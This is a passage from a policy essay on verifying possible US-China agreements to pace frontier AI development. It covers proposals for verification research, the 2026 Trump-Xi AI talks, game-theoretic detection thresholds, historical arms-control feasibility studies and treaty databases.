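The conditional rule is easier to accept than a halt because it imposes no limits until someone crosses a threshold. It is also harder to check, because research that makes a model more capable and research that makes it safer can use the same chips and similar training methods. IFP says that a rule permitting reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, only if the aim is to make the model safer "may be impossible to verify in principle". Two rival governments would probably need a cruder rule, such as a limit on the share of chips used for research.

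IFP also does not specify what obligations a country would have to others if one of its developers crossed a threshold. Until governments settle that, pacing is a domestic policy that several countries might adopt, which falls short of international control.

### Building the checks

By some optimistic measures, IFP reports, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification for AI. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which industry would run with CAISI, the US government centre that evaluates AI models. The consortium would set goals, pay for research and coordinate four projects:

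- **Shared test hardware.** One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions.
- **Small prizes.** Researchers would compete on well-defined problems, such as telling from power readings whether a data centre is training a model, even when the owner tries to disguise it.
- **A contest between cheats and inspectors.** Each team would run real AI work on its own small cluster under a mock treaty. Teams would win prizes for breaking the treaty unnoticed or for proving that another team had broken it.
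- **A fully verifiable data centre.** This pilot would show whether the separate checks work together on frontier workloads at a reasonable cost. Intelligence agencies would try to defeat them.

The contest is the most useful of these ideas because it would produce evidence about how often cheating is detected, and almost nobody has such evidence. IFP accepts that no contest could match the efforts of a real intelligence service.

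IFP also admits that foreign governments may distrust technology that Washington helped to build, but it thinks speed matters more. That judgement is doubtful, because many AI checks would have to work inside Chinese data centres, with China's consent. IFP's model for a related military research programme is Project Vela, the seismology programme of the 1960s, but Vela's instruments worked from outside the Soviet Union, so it didn't matter whether Moscow trusted them.

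In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, twelve Chinese and Western authors look for ways to develop checks that both countries would trust, drawing on lessons from past cooperation (Shih, Song et al., 2026). They start by turning broad goals into claims that someone can check. For example, a promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to verify, but a promise that a particular site will do no training above 10^26 FLOP is specific enough.

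Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches, which they treat as complementary:

| Approach | What it broadly relies on |
|---|---|
| Oversight-based | People and institutions, such as auditors and inspectors |
| Proof-based | Technical evidence that a claim is true, such as cryptographic records |
| Infrastructure-based | The chips and data centres themselves |

The paper acknowledges that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both sides could accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and industry. It shows that experts from rival countries can agree on a common description of the problem, but not that either government would accept a particular check.

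### What the governments have agreed

After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* noted that Washington had issued no parallel statement.

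The first talks took place in September, as part of trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). American officials proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. At the time, Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI (Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026)).

Xi then visited Washington, and when the visit ended the two governments each published a text of their agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts together, and they match closely. The countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", a name Trump prefers.

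In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) points out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make accidents and misunderstandings less likely. The two countries had already reached a related agreement in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, which also had no inspectors.

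Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on security risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

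The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

| Date in 2026 | What was agreed or described | Evidence |
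|---|---|---|
| May | Talks between the governments | Chinese announcement |
| September | A continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Matching texts from both governments |
| 19 November | "Joint" or "minimum" guardrails | Trump's description and news reports |
| 19 November | AI to stay under human control | China's written account of Xi's remarks |
| 20 November | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent's television interview |

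Only the September agreement appears in documents from both sides, and it commits them to talk. Neither government has publicly accepted a limit on AI development or offered to let the other check one.

### When restraint pays

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows alone risks falling behind. American companies and officials fear that slowing alone would give China the lead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House.

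A table with invented scores illustrates each country's incentives. A higher score means a better outcome for that country. China scores lower than the United States under a joint slowdown because it would start it behind in AI.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States slows** | US 3, China 2 | US 0, China 5 |
| **United States races** | US 5, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Without checks, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China slows, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. China has the same incentive to race, so both race and each gets 1, although both would prefer a joint slowdown.

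The answer changes if governments think the race is dangerous enough. Suppose each values winning alone at only 1, because the winner might lose control of its own AI. Each would then slow down if it expected the other to, and checks would mainly reassure them. Credible evidence of danger can therefore partly substitute for verification, which is one reason an incident channel might matter more than its modest terms suggest.

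Checks change the answer by making secret racing less attractive. Suppose a country that promised to slow has a probability p of getting caught in time. Once it is caught, the other country races too, and the cheat gets 1 instead of 5. Cheating is then worth, on average:

5(1 − p) + 1p = 5 − 4p

The United States would keep its promise if this were no more than 3, which requires a detection probability of at least 50%. China would need at least 75%, because it gets only 2 from keeping its promise. Penalties and rewards reduce these figures:

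| Arrangement | Detection needed to deter the United States | Detection needed to deter China |
|---|---|---|
| Checks alone | 50% | 75% |
| A penalty that costs a caught cheat 2 more points | 33% | 50% |
| Benefits that make a joint slowdown worth 1 more point to China | 50% | 50% |
| Both | 33% | 33% |

Detection counts only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a secret project takes 12 months to produce a serious advantage, and the other country needs three months to respond. Inspectors then have nine months to find the project. If they have a 10% chance of finding it each month, their chance of finding it in time is 1 − 0.9^9, or about 61%. That chance of detection would deter the United States in this example but not China.

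Now suppose automated research lets the project succeed in six months. Equally skilled inspectors would have only three months, and their chance of finding it in time would fall to 27%, too low to deter either country even with both the penalty and the benefits.

The United States leads China by about eight months, according to IFP, so a secret Chinese project would first have to catch up, giving inspectors longer to find it, while a secret American project would widen the gap from its first day. China therefore has good reason to demand faster checks than the United States does.

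Real governments don't know these scores. They also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to keep promises. But a false alarm could end an agreement that both were keeping, a risk the example doesn't include.

### Would China accept second place?

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. China's latest five-year plan supports this view, because it sets the goal of leading the world in science and technology. Trump has expressed the same attitude, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

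A deal that limits how fast both countries may improve their AI would keep the gap between them roughly the same, leaving China in second place. A ceiling on how advanced their AI may become would let China catch up while the United States waits, so it should be easier for China to accept and harder for the United States. Negotiators could combine the two by agreeing on a ceiling that rises slowly.

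Chinese authors are open to verification. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and argues that cryptography can prove a claim to outsiders without exposing the model. Full cryptographic proofs are still far too slow for frontier models, but the goal is close to what Western researchers want. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, urges both governments to move quickly and says their views on AI safety are converging.

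Chinese state media and commentators were more suspicious, Asia Times reports. They thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and they expected more American restrictions regardless. An analysis from Fudan University predicts that talks run by trade officials will focus on export controls and model governance. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI but is willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

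The academics' support for technical checks is encouraging, but they don't speak for the government. The government's public statements on the talks call for dialogue and human control, both of which it could endorse without admitting inspectors.

### Threats and rewards

Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring China into a mutual deal. The strongest form of pressure is restricting China's access to computing power. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China, and that tighter export controls could raise that to well over a hundred times. China still gets advanced chips through legal sales and smuggling, and rents others abroad. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which IFP calls the best Chinese model, on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

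A threat works only if the other side believes that agreeing will remove it. The United States tightened its chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the restrictions as a test of improved relations between the two countries. If Beijing expects new restrictions whatever it does, it has little reason to make concessions. Commentators in China also expect restrictions to make Chinese companies more self-sufficient, which would weaken the threat over time. Washington would have more leverage if it offered to relax specific controls in return for specific limits.

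This conflicts with part of IFP's plan. IFP wants to lengthen the American lead, possibly to more than two years, so that US companies can afford to spend more on safety. A longer lead would make slowing down less risky for the United States, but it would also make a joint slowdown worth less to China, unless the limit allowed China to catch up.

China would find a slowdown more attractive if it got something in return. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries share information about emerging threats and ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading control. It notes that technical research on frontier AI safety is newer in China, so China might learn more from the exchange. Sharing a test is safer than sharing a model, although a good test for dangerous abilities could help someone build a model that has them.

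Trade offers larger rewards. The leaders discussed roughly $60 billion of tariff reductions in Shenzhen, and trade officials have handled the AI talks, so negotiators could exchange concessions on trade for concessions on AI. But a dispute over tariffs could then interrupt cooperation on AI safety.

**Threatened sabotage.** In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states could deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage projects that pursue it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction. Attacks might escalate from hacking to, in the extreme case, missile strikes on a data centre. In the scoring example, this threat makes racing less attractive even without a treaty.

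A government still can't sabotage a project it hasn't found, so sabotage would work better against a huge data centre than against a small team with a better algorithm. Each country would have to judge how far along its rival was, and a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat of sabotage could also make inspections harder to arrange, because a country that declared its data centres would be telling its rival what to target. As a last resort, the threat may discourage a country from openly racing for dominance, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement.

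### Can the checks be ready in time?

The Oxford-led study by Harack and colleagues judged that verifying rules on data-centre AI appears possible within a few years, given serious effort. If "a few years" turned out to mean five, and the work began in December 2026, the checks would be ready at the end of 2031. IFP collects several forecasts for automated AI research:

| Forecast | Date | When verification arrives, if it takes five years |
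|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2026: AI may be one to two years from building its own successor | January 2027 to January 2028 | About four to five years late |
| Altman: OpenAI aims for a "true automated researcher" | March 2028 | Nearly four years late |
| METR's simple model: over 99% of AI research tasks automated | By 2032 | At about the same time |

The first two dates come from executives who are trying to build these systems and raise money for them, while METR's comes from extending trends. The dates also refer to different milestones, and research could be fully automated without progress becoming much faster. But a government that planned around the latest date would have no margin for error, and the work can't start until someone pays for it. Even IFP's best case, an American lead of more than two years, would cover only part of a five-year wait.

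More funding could shorten the wait, as it did for nuclear test detection in the early 1960s. AI might also speed up the engineering, but governments would still have to install equipment at foreign sites and persuade each other to trust it.

If governments needed an agreement sooner, IFP expects them to rely on intrusive measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. Inspectors can confirm that a building has no power much more easily than they can judge what its chips are computing. An early agreement might therefore require switching off entire sites, including ones that serve hospitals or do safety research. IFP warns that without better verification, an agreement described as pacing AI development could in practice pause it.

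The current talks could make such a blunt agreement less likely. The Center for American Progress called for a joint statement from the two presidents, but IFP's suggestions are more practical. It wants the two sides to draw up common guidelines for managing automated research and to discuss which checks each would accept, and whether the two sides or a third party would do the checking. Common guidelines have a precedent, since American and Chinese companies both signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Agreeing on inspections would be new. Officials could start by testing equipment together at a data centre that neither government considers secret.

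## How the feasibility studies compare

Before officials rely on any such equipment, they need to know whether the whole system could work. Scientists have given governments this kind of advice since 1946, and their record suggests seven questions to ask about a feasibility study:

1. Did the authors define the smallest violation that matters, and how much warning other countries need?
2. Did they try out the methods, or extrapolate from a few observations?
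3. Did they examine what a determined cheat would do?
4. Did they keep technical findings apart from political judgements?
5. Did experts from rival states take part?
6. Did they estimate the cost, and name the research that would reduce the uncertainty?
7. Did anyone revise the findings as evidence came in?

| Test | American report, 1946 | UN scientists, 1946 | Geneva experts, 1958 | Biological weapons experts, 1993 | Test-ban seismologists, 1976–96 | AI studies, 2025–26 |
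|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violation and warning | Warning time only | Neither | Violation only | Neither | Left to governments | Rarely both |
| Trials | None | None | One explosion | Two inspections | Three large trials | Small prototypes |
| Evasion | Yes | Partly | Too little | Too little | Too little | Yes, mostly on paper |
| Politics kept apart | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
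| Rival experts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Cost and research | No | No | Not until 1959 | Cost was one criterion | Partly, through trials | More on research than cost |
| Revision | No | Partly | Within months | Only the list of measures | After each trial | Sometimes |

### Too much confidence, then too little

The seismologists who worked together from 1976 did best, but they took twenty years, and they ran their trials on earthquakes, which nobody was trying to conceal. The American consultants of 1946 thought harder about cheating than most of their successors, but they had no Soviet colleague and wrongly believed that plutonium could be made unusable in bombs. The UN's scientists were more careful, but diplomats soon overstated their finding.

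The Geneva experts gave numbers, so other scientists could find their mistakes within months. The biological weapons experts of 1993 gave no detection rates, and when the United States rejected inspections in 2001, their supporters had no estimate of how often inspectors would detect cheating.

Feasibility studies can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and both errors affected the test-ban talks within five months. The experts' 5-kiloton estimate of August 1958 went well beyond their evidence, and the 20-kiloton figure that replaced it in January 1959 proved far too pessimistic.

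A stated margin of error would have made the new figure less alarming. The magnitude of the experts' single test explosion was uncertain by 0.4, which is a factor of about four in the size of the explosion by the formula American seismologists used in 1959. The old figure of "5 kilotons" could therefore have meant anything from about 1 to 20, and the new figure was at the edge of that range.

Overconfidence in verification can leave a weapons programme undiscovered, as in Iraq before 1991. Excessive pessimism can keep governments from agreeing to a treaty, and that harm is harder to see because there is no agreement to examine.

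American law guards mainly against overconfidence about verification. When judging whether an arms control agreement is verifiable, the Secretary of State must assume under the U.S. Code that the other side could use any concealment the text doesn't expressly forbid. This is a sensible way to look for loopholes, and it gives negotiators a reason to list forbidden kinds of concealment in the treaty. But an official who counts every conceivable trick, however difficult, will find few agreements verifiable.

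How much risk to accept is a political decision. Daley (2026) makes this point in *Proving the Negative* about the numbers of inspections Moscow and Washington proposed in 1963, and expects AI to make such disputes worse. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the treaty will then use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

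Daley wants researchers to test AI verification against methods of cheating that both sides agreed on beforehand, disclose their funding, let others repeat the work, and publish confidence intervals. This would make it harder to invent a technical objection late in the talks, though it wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable.

### Where the AI studies are weakest

The recent AI studies address evasion better than most of their predecessors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND-led study, treats cheating as a serious problem and separates technical questions from political ones. Inspectors might prove that a developer stayed below a compute limit, but someone else has to show that the limit makes anyone safer.

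The team had much less evidence about whether the methods work, since nobody has yet built or attacked many of the devices. Its case for six layers of verification also depends on the layers failing independently. If each layer has a 50% chance of catching a cheat and all six are fully independent, at least one will succeed 98% of the time. But if one loyal group can defeat all three human layers, and one design flaw can defeat all three technical layers, the figure falls to 75%. The team calls the layers "largely independent", but only trials could confirm this.

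The five-year forecast in the Oxford-led study by Harack and colleagues is more useful than a claim that verification is possible "eventually". However, the five years begin only when governments make a serious effort, so the forecast may be hard to disprove.

Koopmanschap and Barten left out consumer graphics chips, and it is unclear whether a violator could use those instead. Their analysis applies to any compute limit, so governments can't use it to determine which limit they need. Parshall's work on electricity records comes closest to defining both the violation and the warning time, but it depends on an honest government supplying the records.

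*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* has the least to measure of the feasibility studies. Scher's ranked list omits the least promising methods, so readers can't check what he rejected or why, and it gives no detection rates.

Chinese experts have had little part in this work. The paper by Shih and colleagues is an exception, but its Chinese and Western authors compared approaches rather than testing equipment together. Cost is also poorly understood. IFP's estimate for a prototype cluster is little help in predicting the cost of monitoring every large data centre in two rival countries.

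The most serious gap is the lack of measured detection rates at realistic scale. Any compute limit adds a second uncertainty, because Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress implies that the compute needed for a given capability could fall by a factor of 4 to 2,500 over two years. The seismologists of 1958 faced a much smaller error, which more research soon reduced.

### An early case for optimism

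*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the verification of AI treaties fairly favorably with nuclear inspections. It covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet limits on their own arsenals, and test bans. Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND study, did most of this research as a contractor with OpenAI's policy team.

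In each group, Baker found that the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failures, although weaker predecessors had missed serious violations. Baker concluded with "qualified optimism" that states could check the training of large AI models, provided they prepared by developing affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and by setting up a first, incomplete inspection system that they could expand quickly in a crisis. All the strongest nuclear systems had grown out of weaker ones. For example, the two superpowers inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

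The record is encouraging but limited, because states made at most a few known attempts to cheat under each of these systems. Even if inspectors caught all three of three attempts, the true detection rate could still be as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level. Violations that nobody discovered would also be missing from the record.

Baker's 2023 plan relied on mechanisms built into AI chips, but in later work, by 2025, these were only one of six layers. Reasoning models have also made it riskier to monitor only training.

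Nuclear inspections look more fragile now that Iran has shut inspectors out. On the other hand, AI security has since reached the agenda of the American and Chinese presidents. Baker had expected governments to resist costly AI inspections because AI security was a low priority. Most of the preparations are still missing, and governments have not created even a limited inspection system.

### What many agreements show together

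A few famous cases can mislead, so a larger sample helps. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements going back to 1817, maintained by Uppsala University in Sweden. In April 2026, about 60 researchers and students spent two days analysing the database for lessons about AI, and their results are preliminary.

Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight:

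- **Verified compliance:** someone with rights of access checks what states report.
- **Demonstrated compliance:** states report on themselves.
- **Consultation:** states can raise concerns, but nothing binding follows.
- **None:** the agreement has no oversight.

Nearly 40% of the agreements had no verification, making these the largest group. A heading in the article describes this as 40% of all regulated weapons, but the team counted agreements, so an obscure nineteenth-century pact counts as much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The team also applies its definition of verification inconsistently. It describes verification as checking by an independent body, but includes treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other.

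The trend over time is more worrying for AI. States made 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Governments may have needed fewer new treaties once the main ones existed, but the decline probably means that few of today's diplomats have negotiated an inspection system.

In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues examined who does the inspecting under 99 verification mechanisms (separate provisions for checking compliance) in 31 agreements. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. In larger agreements, an international body did the inspecting under 18 of 38. Such bodies also handled 9 of the 13 provisions for checks on a suspected violation.

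Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, used the same 99 mechanisms, though they count 33 treaties. They found that international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did when inspecting each other. They propose that an AI agency monitor computing continuously and that any unexplained reading automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government has to accuse another. The chemical weapons treaty's unused challenge inspections support that idea, but the statistics on their own are weaker evidence than they appear, because a treaty with ten mechanisms counts ten times and the 99 mechanisms therefore represent far fewer than 99 independent decisions.

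In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) asked whether more dangerous weapons get stronger verification. They scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access counted most, followed by whether inspections were automatic and how many stages of a weapon's life they covered. Inspectors' independence and provisions on satellites and other national monitoring counted for less.

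| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I (American and Soviet long-range weapons) | 58.69 |
| New START (its successor) | 56.84 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | 53.74 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but the biological weapons treaty is a clear exception. The team concludes that political conditions explain such cases better than the weapon's danger does, and that two equally matched rivals can demand more from each other. The scores depend on the team's weights and on what a treaty provides for, which may differ from what inspectors achieve. The top four agreements in the table have all expired or broken down, so strong verification evidently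 doesn't make an agreement last.

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) tested whether intrusive checks put states off joining agreements by looking at the gap between how many countries sign and how many ratify. Neither the number of verification mechanisms nor the number of parties had a statistically significant relationship with this gap, though agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps. The researchers suspect that domestic politics explains the gap, such as the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the US Senate, but they base this on individual cases and earlier research.

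This finding is seriously limited because the database contains only agreements that states reached. It leaves out failures such as the negotiations for a full test ban in 1963 and a biological inspection protocol in 2001, which broke down partly over inspections. The result suggests that strict checks needn't stop states from ratifying a treaty they have signed, but it can't rule out that such checks sometimes stop them from signing one.

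### Why states accept limits at all

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre argue that whether states limit a weapon depends on desirability and feasibility. States find a limit desirable when the weapon seems more horrible or destabilising than useful. They have given up chemical weapons on a large scale but not nuclear weapons, which are far more destructive, because nuclear weapons are much more valuable to them. Feasibility depends on clear rules, states' ability to comply and to check that others comply, and the number of countries that have to agree.

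The ability to comply is easy to overlook. In August 1940, German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both countries abandoned the restraint they had shown towards cities. A developer could break an AI treaty by accident if a training run used more compute than planned, so governments would need a way to resolve errors before retaliating.

Lamberth and Scharre find that fear of retaliation in kind does more to keep states within limits than a treaty's legal status. In a related finding, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2019) concluded that technical solutions sometimes made it possible to settle disputes under American and Russian treaties, but that success often depended on whether both governments still wanted arms control.

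The account fits past cases well, though a weapon's military value is easier to judge after states have given it up. It concerns military uses of AI, and Lamberth and Scharre think a ban on all of them is unworkable. Limits on training large models would better meet several of their conditions. A compute limit is a clear rule, and two countries own most of the chips. The regime could tolerate some leaks because a cheat needs so many chips. Desirability is the difficult condition to meet, since both governments think AI is extremely valuable.

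### How AI differs from earlier technologies

Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. This makes control harder because a company, unlike an army, might move to a country with laxer rules. Voluntary promises are a poor substitute for control. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment that found companies kept an average of 53% of their commitments to the White House. Recruiting inspectors would also be difficult, because nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

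Private researchers have sometimes restrained themselves. Vermeer describes how scientists in the 1970s paused some genetic engineering experiments until they had agreed on safety rules, and university and industrial laboratories everywhere observed the pause. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies, in violation of Chinese regulations, and colleagues who had known about the work hadn't stopped it. AI companies also have much more money at stake than the geneticists did.

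The ease of copying software is a bigger obstacle to control than private ownership. A government can order a company to stop, but it can't recall every copy of a stolen model. Lamberth and Scharre add that a state could change a weapon's software as soon as inspectors left, far faster than it could build another missile. They suggest continuous monitoring, but an innocent update just before a conflict might then look like a violation. But copying also lets inspectors repeat part of a computation to check it.

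AI capabilities also change substantially every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical weapons treaty's inspection rules of 1997 still largely work. States can get around a narrow rule. Before the First World War, they banned poison gas released from projectiles, and Germany then released chlorine from canisters. Similarly, a treaty that limited only training compute would invite developers to improve their models in other ways. Acting early still has some advantage, because armed forces give up a weapon more easily before they depend on it.

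The danger from AI is harder to picture than a nuclear explosion, which makes costly limits harder to justify. Vermeer wrote in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war. The incidents of July 2026 made loss of control more concrete, but they did little visible damage.

The small number of chip factories and the heavy power use of large training sites make international control of AI easier. These advantages apply mainly to big training runs and will shrink if smaller clusters become enough to train advanced AI.

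Military value may be the hardest difference between AI and nuclear weapons to overcome. There is no obvious point at which more AI capability adds little, as there is with more nuclear weapons, and a small lead in AI might become permanent. Daley thinks the two powers could still accept monitoring that only warned each of what the other was training, as long as neither expected a brief lead to become permanent. If the power in the lead did expect this, it would have little reason to take part.
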